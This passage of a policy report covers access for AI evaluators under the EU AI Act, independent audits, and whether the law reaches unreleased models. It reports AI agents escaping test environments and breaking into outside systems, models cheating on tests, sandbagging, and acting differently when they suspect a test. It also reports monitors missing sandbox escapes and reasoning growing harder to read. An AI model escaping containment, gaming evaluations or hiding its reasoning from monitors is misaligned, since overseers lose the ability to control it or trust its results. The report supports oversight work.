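The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department centre now called CAISSI, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without people directing the work. Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing a limit on how fast a model's abilities grow, because the government would need to measure those abilities repeatedly while the company was still developing the model.

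Jacobs compared AI to other industries, saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack into other companies' systems (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said, more mildly, that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before the systems are widely used.

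The sponsors accept that such powers need limits. They promised the companies due process, and Jacobs described the emergency power to stop a model as "targeted", for cases of serious and immediate danger. That power would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, to allow time to prepare. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the bill's biggest problem. A model at the frontier when Congress passes the law could be obsolete before evaluators arrive.

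Embedding evaluators in companies has drawbacks even where the law is clear. Evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may come to see problems as the developers do, or may hope to work for the company later. After an accident, a company could argue that the evaluators' presence amounted to government approval of the model. A permanent team at every leading company would also require many skilled people, and the AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

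### Independent auditors under public rules

If governments cannot hire enough evaluators, they could require companies to give outside evaluators access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and several dozen co-authors, develops this idea in detail. It proposes that private auditors, some of them non-profits, verify AI companies' claims about safety and security and judge the companies' practices against relevant standards. The auditors would see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

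The argument for independent auditors is that they could avoid the problems with three alternatives. Publishing more information cannot create well-founded trust by itself, because many important details are rightly secret and only experts can interpret them. Letting companies assess their own work has gone badly in other industries. Governments could do the whole job only if they had enough experts and kept up with a fast-moving technology. There are precedents for using outside auditors, since companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks.

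An audit of this kind would cover the whole company. A test of the public model might show that it refuses to help anyone attack a hospital, but it would not reveal whether thieves could steal the weights from badly protected servers, staff could misuse a version without safeguards, or managers had overruled the safety team to meet a release date. Auditors would therefore also interview staff and examine security practices, internal decisions, and records of how the company uses its computing power. They would look for risks from deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

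*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence their findings deserve. The levels do not measure how safe a model is, so an audit at the highest level could still conclude that a model is dangerous.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them. This is the best of current practice. | A starting point for all frontier AI |
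| AAL-2 | A fuller picture of risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Research and later trials, since it is not yet feasible |

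At the lowest level, for example, an auditor may have to trust that the model the company supplied for testing is the one its customers use, while at the highest the auditor would have to prove it. That standard is so demanding that, for now, no audit can rule out a determined attempt by a company to mislead its auditors.

A company can change a model or the software around it within days of an audit. Each report would therefore state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, and would look again after a major release or a serious incident.

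The obvious weakness is that an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between companies and auditors in either direction. The EU's implementing regulation has no such waiting period for its experts. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It proposes an "auditor of auditors" to oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. This body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

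The co-authors concede that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality. Some of the co-authors have an interest in the outcome because they work for METR and Apollo, which would be natural candidates for the new role.

Mandatory audits have broad political support. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told US Senate leaders in September that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". They also insisted that the government set the standards, since an audit against a company's own standards can show only that the company followed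 them.

US bills that rely on outside evaluators differ in how strict they are, so using private auditors doesn't by itself make a system lenient. The Republican Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, required independent audits, with duties that varied by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version keeps the outside evaluators but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be much stricter. It also relies on independent organisations for the testing, but it would forbid the release of an advanced model without the government's approval.

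Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The laboratories they examined could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. After an unfavorable audit, however, a laboratory could still hire a different evaluator for the next one. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could then block the model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

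Anthropic called these "sensible policies", but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that they could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise the draft after the backlash. The critics' point applies to any auditing scheme, because even an excellent audit achieves little if the authority that receives it can act only when disaster is close.

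### What access does not reveal

Even with better access, a regulator may not learn everything it needs to know. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a safety claim also rests on judgements about what counts as safe, which evidence is conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies make these judgements themselves and often present them as technical matters.

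Her first example is OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When Astra refused a task in a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A model that completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 30 would score 70% under OpenAI's rule, 40% if refusals count as failures, and 57% if the evaluator leaves them out. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, because it risks overstating a danger rather than missing it. But OpenAI decided for itself which error was worse, and it was free to choose a different rule.

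Deeper access would help with this example, since an evaluator could test a version that does not refuse. It would help less with her second example, in which OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway because it regarded the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An evaluator can measure how often monitoring fails, but someone still has to judge how much failure is acceptable.

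The third example is a decision by management. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but she objects to leaving such decisions to a company's goodwill.

She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list, or taxonomy, of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make value judgements. The list could follow the stages of the Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. At each point, a provider would state what it decided and on what principles. The AI Office would not prescribe the answer, because Martino Lena thinks fixed standards would struggle to keep up with the technology, but it could compare companies. If four providers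 counted refusals as successes and a fifth counted them as failures, the AI Office would know to ask the fifth why its model looked safer.

The scheme would be cheap and would expose few trade secrets, so it would suit a regulator that prefers dialogue. It would also show auditors which decisions to examine. But companies could fill in the list with bland statements, or state one principle and follow another. The AI Office would need access to records and models to check what companies wrote, and Martino Lena herself calls access the first step.

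### The home government decides

Unlike everyone discussed so far, who wants more outsiders to examine frontier models, the US administration has been more concerned with limiting who can use them. Anthropic used to choose which organisations received its Mythos model for cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the government had to approve both lists of partners. The White House called participation "voluntary", but two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who got access. A month earlier, the US directive had barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

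The security argument for such control is that a model able to find unknown software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. If hospitals, banks and power companies receive it early, they can repair their systems before criminals find the same flaws. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and nobody can take back a leaked method. A company may not know that a customer is working for a foreign intelligence service, but its government might. The government can also test a model against military networks whose details it would never show to a private auditor or a foreign regulator.

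Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. If a model has found a way to weaken encryption that many organisations still use, there are good reasons to limit the details to a few people until those organisations have replaced it. Sending the details to regulators in dozens of countries would increase the risk considerably.

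The White House describes its arrangement as voluntary, so at least officially it depends on the companies' consent. The MONITOR Act would give the government's role a firmer basis, and Hashim and colleagues say that its licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A government can control who sees a model while leaving much of the examination to others. The administration doesn't claim that only officials can test models, and a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

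US government control would be a problem for other countries because they use the same models and software. A hospital in Munich may have a flaw that an American model found, but the German authorities would learn of it only when Washington chose to tell them. The US government might delay because it wanted to use the flaw for spying, or because the news would hurt an important American company. InternetUA reports that Virkkunen wants the EU to avoid depending on any one company or foreign country for critical technology. US government control would leave the EU dependent on both.

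### Where the views part

One case shows where the four views disagree. Suppose an American company finishes training a model and finds that the model can break into hospital networks. The company plans to use it internally for six months before releasing it. The AI Office wants to know how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards will work.

Because the model is not yet on the market, the AI Office first needs to know whether European law covers it. If it does, the Office must decide whether the company's reports are enough, or whether it has to test the version without safeguards or inspect the weights. It then needs people who can run those tests and understand the results. Even then, the US government might forbid the company to cooperate. These are questions of legal reach, depth of access, capacity and foreign control, and each view depends on different answers.

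| View | Legal reach | Depth of access | Capacity | Foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue first | Companies will discuss unreleased models even if the law doesn't compel them to. | Documents are enough in most cases. | A small office can check documents and run an occasional test. | Companies remain free to answer the AI Office. |
| Government evaluators inside companies | The law covers development and internal use. | Only deep and continuous access reveals a danger in time. | The state can staff a team at every leading company. | The home government lets foreign officials in. |
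| Independent auditors | The law or a contract opens the whole company to audit. | Auditors need deep access, and more of it for greater certainty. | Private auditing can grow quickly without losing quality. | Auditors may share their findings abroad. |
| Home government decides | The home government has authority over its developers before release. | A few trusted bodies can see enough to judge the danger. | The home government has the experts or can hire them. | It can keep others out, and its allies will trust its judgement. |

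The answers affect one another. If documents were usually enough, the AI Office could manage with a small staff, and an American ban on foreign access to models would do less harm, as long as the company could still send its reports. If only white-box tests could be trusted, the AI Office would need many more specialists, and the United States could block its work much more easily. Legal reach matters most to supporters of embedded evaluators, who mainly argue that the danger begins before release. If European law starts only when a model reaches the market, a FAST team would need new legislation before it could do the work Hungary proposed it for.

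## Whether the law reaches models that have not been released

Suppose the company whose model can break into hospital networks uses it internally for six months. This would not be unusual. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and OpenAI and Anthropic used several later models in their own work before releasing them. The AI Office's powers apply to general-purpose models on the EU market, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on that market. So the AI Office can examine this model during the six months only if the company's internal use legally counts as placing it on the market.

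The months before release matter because a company's strongest models are often unreleased. METR estimated in spring 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. In the worked example above, the deadline for access came three and a half months after the AI Office's first letter, and by then the company might well have a newer model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo, predicts that companies will use their most advanced future systems in-house first, and calls this a key source of both benefits and risks. A model used inside the company may have access that no customer's copy has, such as to the company's code, computing power and even safety monitoring. Companies also use models to help build newer ones, so a fault in one model could affect the next.

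### What the Act covers and what it exempts

The dispute turns on a few phrases in Articles 2 and 3 and in recital 97.

| Provision | Decisive words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1) | "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" | Brings a model under the Act |
| Article 2(6) | "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Exempts systems and models built and used only for science |
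| Article 2(8) | "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" | Exempts research, testing and development before that moment |
| Article 3(11) | "for own use in the Union" | Lets a company put a system into service by using it itself |
| Article 3(63) | "before they are placed on the market" | Keeps models in research or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose model |
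| Recital 97 | "purely internal processes" | Frees a provider from the duties for some models that it uses only itself |

Article 2 of the AI Act treats AI systems and AI models differently. A system comes under the Act when a provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and a company can put a system into service without selling it. For a model, the Act mentions only placing on the market, which means making the model available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. By contrast, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

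The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception fits poorly when an agent escapes from a test and attacks a real network. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and a developer whose agent escapes has not chosen to run such a trial. Other laws still apply, and the company might face a claim for damages or a criminal investigation, but neither would give the AI Office access to the model.

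Article 2 also excludes AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies or operates them. A hacking tool built for one intelligence service and offered to nobody else falls outside the Act. Recital 24 brings a military system back into scope if someone uses it for civilian purposes, and a chatbot that a company sells to both banks and armies is covered from the start. The exclusion mentions only systems, not models, so a company that sold the underlying model to a defence ministry in the EU would still have to explain why the sale did not place the model on the market.

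### Two readings of the same text

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers hold that the research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. The wording of the Act supports them. Under recital 97, providers' duties begin "once" a model is on the market, and in ordinary language a company that keeps a model to itself has not put it on any market. The legislators also excluded models in research and development from the definition of a general-purpose model. They wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, presumably on purpose.

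*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Andrš considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because a company may do this entirely with internal models.

Pistillo calls the question open, but sets out two ways to reach a similar conclusion. One is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly. Other EU rules treat any activity in a business setting as commercial, including a company's use of goods in its own business. By that standard, a company makes its model available commercially when its own staff use it at work. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give this reading some support, because they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo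 concedes that this reading may stretch the natural meaning of the words, and that it leaves little difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

He finds the other route more persuasive. A company rarely uses a model on its own. It connects the model to tools, files and other software, and the combination is an AI system. If staff in a Dublin office use that system, the company has put it into service for its own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The AI Office could then evaluate the model even if no customer had ever used it.

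The main difficulty with this argument is that it depends on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot create or override a rule. Pistillo himself relies on this principle to reject a broad reading of recital 109 that would have widened the research exemption. A court might decide that legislators deliberately left internal models out of Article 2 and that recital 97 cannot bring them within the law's scope.

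Recital 97 also lifts the duties when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover a model that screens job applicants, because it affects their rights, and it probably does not cover one that handles customers' complaints, because that is likely to be essential to a service. A model that writes the code for a future chatbot is harder to classify, since the product it might be essential to does not exist yet. But a company that relied on the model for most of its programming would have trouble arguing that it was inessential.

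Pistillo also warns that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them fell outside the Act, the law would perversely cover a company's internal use of a weak, specialised model but not its use of a much more capable general one. This objection is weaker than it looks, because lawyers who exempt the model can accept that the system built on it remains covered. However, the AI Office would still lack the power to evaluate the model itself.

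A company might instead rely on the exemption for scientific research, arguing that its model exists only to study AI. Pistillo looks for the limits of this exemption in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research includes work to improve a factory's output. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research, but a model that searches for ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not.

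The analogy has limits. A very large project can still be scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and the EU's data protection law defines scientific research much more widely, including technological development and privately funded work. Companies would prefer that wider definition. Even under it, they would have to show that science was the model's "sole purpose", and a model that the legal department also used to draft contracts would fail that test.

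### How the readings apply to three models

While the hospital-hacking model is only in testing, the broader reading gives the AI Office little more than the narrow one. Pistillo accepts that the Act exempts a company's work on a model before anyone uses it, but finds it unclear whether the exemption covers every stage from early experiments to safety training. The AI Office would still get some information, because the provider must notify it when the model crosses the computing threshold, and signatories of the Code of Practice promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But these duties are based on the assumption that the model will eventually reach the market. If the company abandons the model after alarming tests, the AI Office may never have a clear legal basis for asking what happened in them.

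The two readings differ once the company uses the model for its own work and has no plans to sell it. On the narrow reading, nothing changes. On the broader one, the answer depends on who uses the model, where and for what. If staff in Dublin use it to write software for European customers, the AI Office has a reasonable case that the law applies. If only researchers in San Francisco use it, to look for better training methods, the case is much weaker, because the company has not put a system into service in the EU.

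Article 2 covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so sending a system's output to colleagues in Dublin might bring that system under the Act. The AI Office would then need a further argument that the Act also covers the model inside the system. A company could avoid this dispute by keeping its best model, and everything the model produced, away from its European staff. It could confine automated AI research this way fairly easily, even though the Code of Practice lists the ability to do such research as a source of systemic risk.

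The AI Office's position is strongest when the internal model is a version of one that the company has already released, such as a helpful-only version or one trained further since the release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and count the provider's later development as part of the same model, so giving the internal version a new name doesn't make it a new model. The exclusion for research done before a model is put on the market is also much weaker here, because the released model is already on the market. The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for the same access that employees have.

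A successor from a new training run would be a new model, and the arguments over whether the law covers internal use would apply to it afresh. To tell whether it had the power to examine a model, the AI Office would need to know how the company made it, and usually only the company knows this.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

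The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN General Assembly body of 40 independent experts, examined the OpenAI incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the incident as a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not see stopping this incident as proof that people can reliably control such agents.

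Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Legally, however, the agents were still in testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. The exemption makes most sense if tests stay inside the company, but here another company suffered the consequences. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's investigation of both companies had raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

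On the narrow reading, the law does not reach the research model, because an escape is not a release. On the broader reading, the AI Office would want to know whether OpenAI's staff in Europe also used the model for ordinary work, and whether it came from the same training run as a released model. The AI Office might not need to win either argument, because OpenAI's wording implies that other models were involved, and the Office could investigate one of those if it was already on the market.

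OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This suggests that the company thought the Act might apply, or preferred not to argue about it, but notifying the EU doesn't prevent it from disputing the AI Office's powers later. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not cover future ones.

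### The first information requests and what followed

The AI Office titled each of its 24 August requests "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, a lawyer for providers, providers whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

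The Commission asked the developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models, both online and physically, from theft by a person or an AI. It also asked whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of, which is the question most relevant to unreleased models. Other questions covered how much access outside evaluators received, what companies did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how companies monitored the use of a model after its release.

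Euractiv explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin reports, citing Euronews.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held its special meeting, and Virkkunen gave the opening remarks. According to the European Commission, the experts discussed the incidents, how well people can monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement. Several members had already worked on the questions in dispute. Charlotte Stix and Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Maarten Herbosch wrote the analysis of incident reporting.

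The panel then contributed to the Commission's further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every containment breach by the companies' models, which would include breaches by unreleased models. The AI Office was evidently prepared to ask about such models despite the doubts about its powers.

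Virkkunen has said publicly that the existing law is good enough. At the RAID conference, she mentioned agents that had escaped, inserted malicious code and deceived people, and called the Act a strong basis for dealing with such problems (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). On 9 October she said the rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International, 2026, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*). Five days later, in Dublin, she said the AI Office had begun to enforce them.

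Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) gives the EU's reasoning that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans. That is a good answer for models on the market. For unreleased models, it assumes that the duty to assess risks applies, which is the point in dispute. Virkkunen's assurances show how the Commission intends to use the Act, but they do not bind a court.

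By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any access decision under Article 92. Its report on the panel's 23 November meeting mentions only information requests in connection with the incidents, and the open letter that Uuk summarised that month still urged the Commission to move from requests to evaluations. The Commission could have taken a decision confidentially, but there is no public sign that it did.

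Information requests let the AI Office and providers put off the argument about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The AI Office can present a question about containment as one about how a provider manages the risks of its released models, and the provider can answer without admitting that the Act covers anything else. An access decision would make the argument much harder to put off, because it would have to identify the model the AI Office wanted to test. If that model existed only inside the company, the provider would have to grant access or contest the decision.

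### What would settle the question

A ruling by the EU courts would be the most authoritative answer. To get one, the Commission would probably have to demand access to an internal model, and the provider would have to refuse or challenge the demand. A provider that lost might have to open its other internal models too, while the Commission might stop receiving even the voluntary answers it gets now. A case could also take years, and by then the model in dispute would be obsolete.

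New guidelines would be quicker, because the Commission can issue them without the agreement of Parliament or the member states. They could explain when internal use is essential to a product, when an internal version counts as a separate model, and whether the testing exemption still applies after a model escapes. Companies would then know what to expect. But guidelines only state how the Commission interprets the Act, so a court could reject them, and they cannot remove an exemption in Article 2.

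A lasting solution for models still in testing would therefore probably require amending the Act. Covering internal use would take only a small change, such as adding "putting into service" to Article 2's wording on general-purpose models, or copying California's reference to internal use. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, so the EU can amend the Act fairly quickly when its institutions agree. Extending the Act to testing would be more controversial, because legislators wrote the exemption to protect research. They would also have to decide how close a model's connection with Europe must be for the Act to apply, since an American company could test a model entirely in California and never offer it in the EU.

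## How deep access must go for a test to be trusted

Suppose the law does cover the model that can break into hospital networks, and the AI Office decides to test it. With too little access, the Office may reach the wrong conclusion, but asking for more than it needs exposes the provider's secrets and takes time the Office may not have.

### False negatives and false positives

A false negative misses a real danger. For example, an evaluator reports that a model cannot break into a hospital's network when it can. A false positive shows a danger that doesn't exist or exaggerates one that does. False negatives are usually worse for the public, but a false positive could keep a useful model off the market and would give the provider a good argument in court.

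Safeguards cause many false negatives, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Poor tools cause others. A model attacks a network through a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. Charnock and colleagues point out that changing the scaffold can significantly change the same model's score, and a good scaffold takes time to build.

Too few attempts can also miss a rare success. If the model fails *n* independent attempts on the hospital's server, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 straight failures, and that limit would not apply to a better prompt or scaffold.

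False positives come more often from a lack of information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams. This looked like impressive reasoning, but less so to anyone who knew that the training data might contain many such drawings. Similarly, a model might break into a practice network because it had seen the solution during training, then fail against a real one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

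Models also cheat on tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. When a model cheats successfully and nobody notices, its score overstates the skill being tested. AISI regards its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

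An evaluator can avoid most of these false positives with more time and better information about the training data. The argument for also giving evaluators access to the model's internals is about false negatives.

### What changing a model reveals

The most direct evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon. This kind of training is called unlearning. They saved eight versions of the model from each of eight unlearning methods and added one made by other researchers, for a total of 65.

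They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 techniques. Five changed only the prompt. The other six changed the model by disturbing its internal values as it ran, removing some of its weights, or fine-tuning it.

The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology. The most successful unlearning method brought this down to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt raised the score to just 28%, so an evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best technique that changed the model itself raised the score to 66%.

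Other versions showed the same pattern. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt on 64 of the 65 versions. AISI also contributed a private prompting technique that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. Only one unlearning method largely withstood fine-tuning, and it left the model barely able to write fluently.

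Fine-tuning on biology papers might teach the model the subject rather than uncover what it already knew, in which case the technique would produce false positives. New learning is unlikely to explain the whole recovery, though, because a single step on 64 examples restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. It's hard to see how a model could learn that much biology from so little.

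How much a fine-tuning result matters depends on who can change the model. If criminals can download the weights, fine-tuning shows what they could do with the model. If the weights stay on the company's servers, criminals would need a prompt that works as well, and there may not be one. For closed models, fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious upper estimate of what they could do. It also slightly improves predictions of how well prompt attacks will work. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to prompting results to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

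The study's strongest finding does not require white-box access, although the study is sometimes cited in support of it. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and a provider can offer it through an API without showing anyone the weights. However, two of the five prompting techniques used internal signals that an ordinary API does not reveal. An evaluator with only black-box access would have had weaker tools than the study used, so the gap between black-box and grey-box access may be wider than the study measured.

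All 65 versions came from one small model, and Che and colleagues accept that other models may behave differently. In a smaller experiment with nine versions trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but nine versions were too few to establish whether the results of one predicted the results of the other. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected attacks and defences in a single toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat the comparison on larger models.

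### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently because it is being tested is harder to evaluate than one that lacks an ability or has lost easy access to it. AISI found in 2025 that models could sandbag (deliberately underperform) when prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). AISI had no evidence at the time that models did so spontaneously, but companies have since replaced the models it described.

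Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than what it is able to do. The suspicion matters only if it changes how the model behaves.

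An experiment by the forum writer peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that a model may behave more honestly when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task built as a trap. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. An evaluator who used only the traps would have overestimated the model's honesty. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

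Models can also look worse when they recognize a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results, in one direction if the description was right and in the other if it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark was about.

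To find such a gap, Hsu and Arnesen needed records of how the models behaved with real users. Only the company has these records, and an evaluator could not learn what they contain by studying the weights. Charnock and colleagues do not include such records in their lists of what a company might share.

Evaluators also want more than text because a model's written reasoning, which they often read to find out whether it is sandbagging or suspects a test, is becoming less informative. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got past six minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although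 they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape a deliberately weak simulated test environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models escaped unnoticed in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful.

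These results confirmed a concern AISI had raised earlier. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring might change as AI advances. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a model's text reveals less about what it is doing, there is more reason to examine its internal computations. But that examination may not succeed, and the evidence that it can comes from models with downloadable weights.

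### The proposed Access Levels

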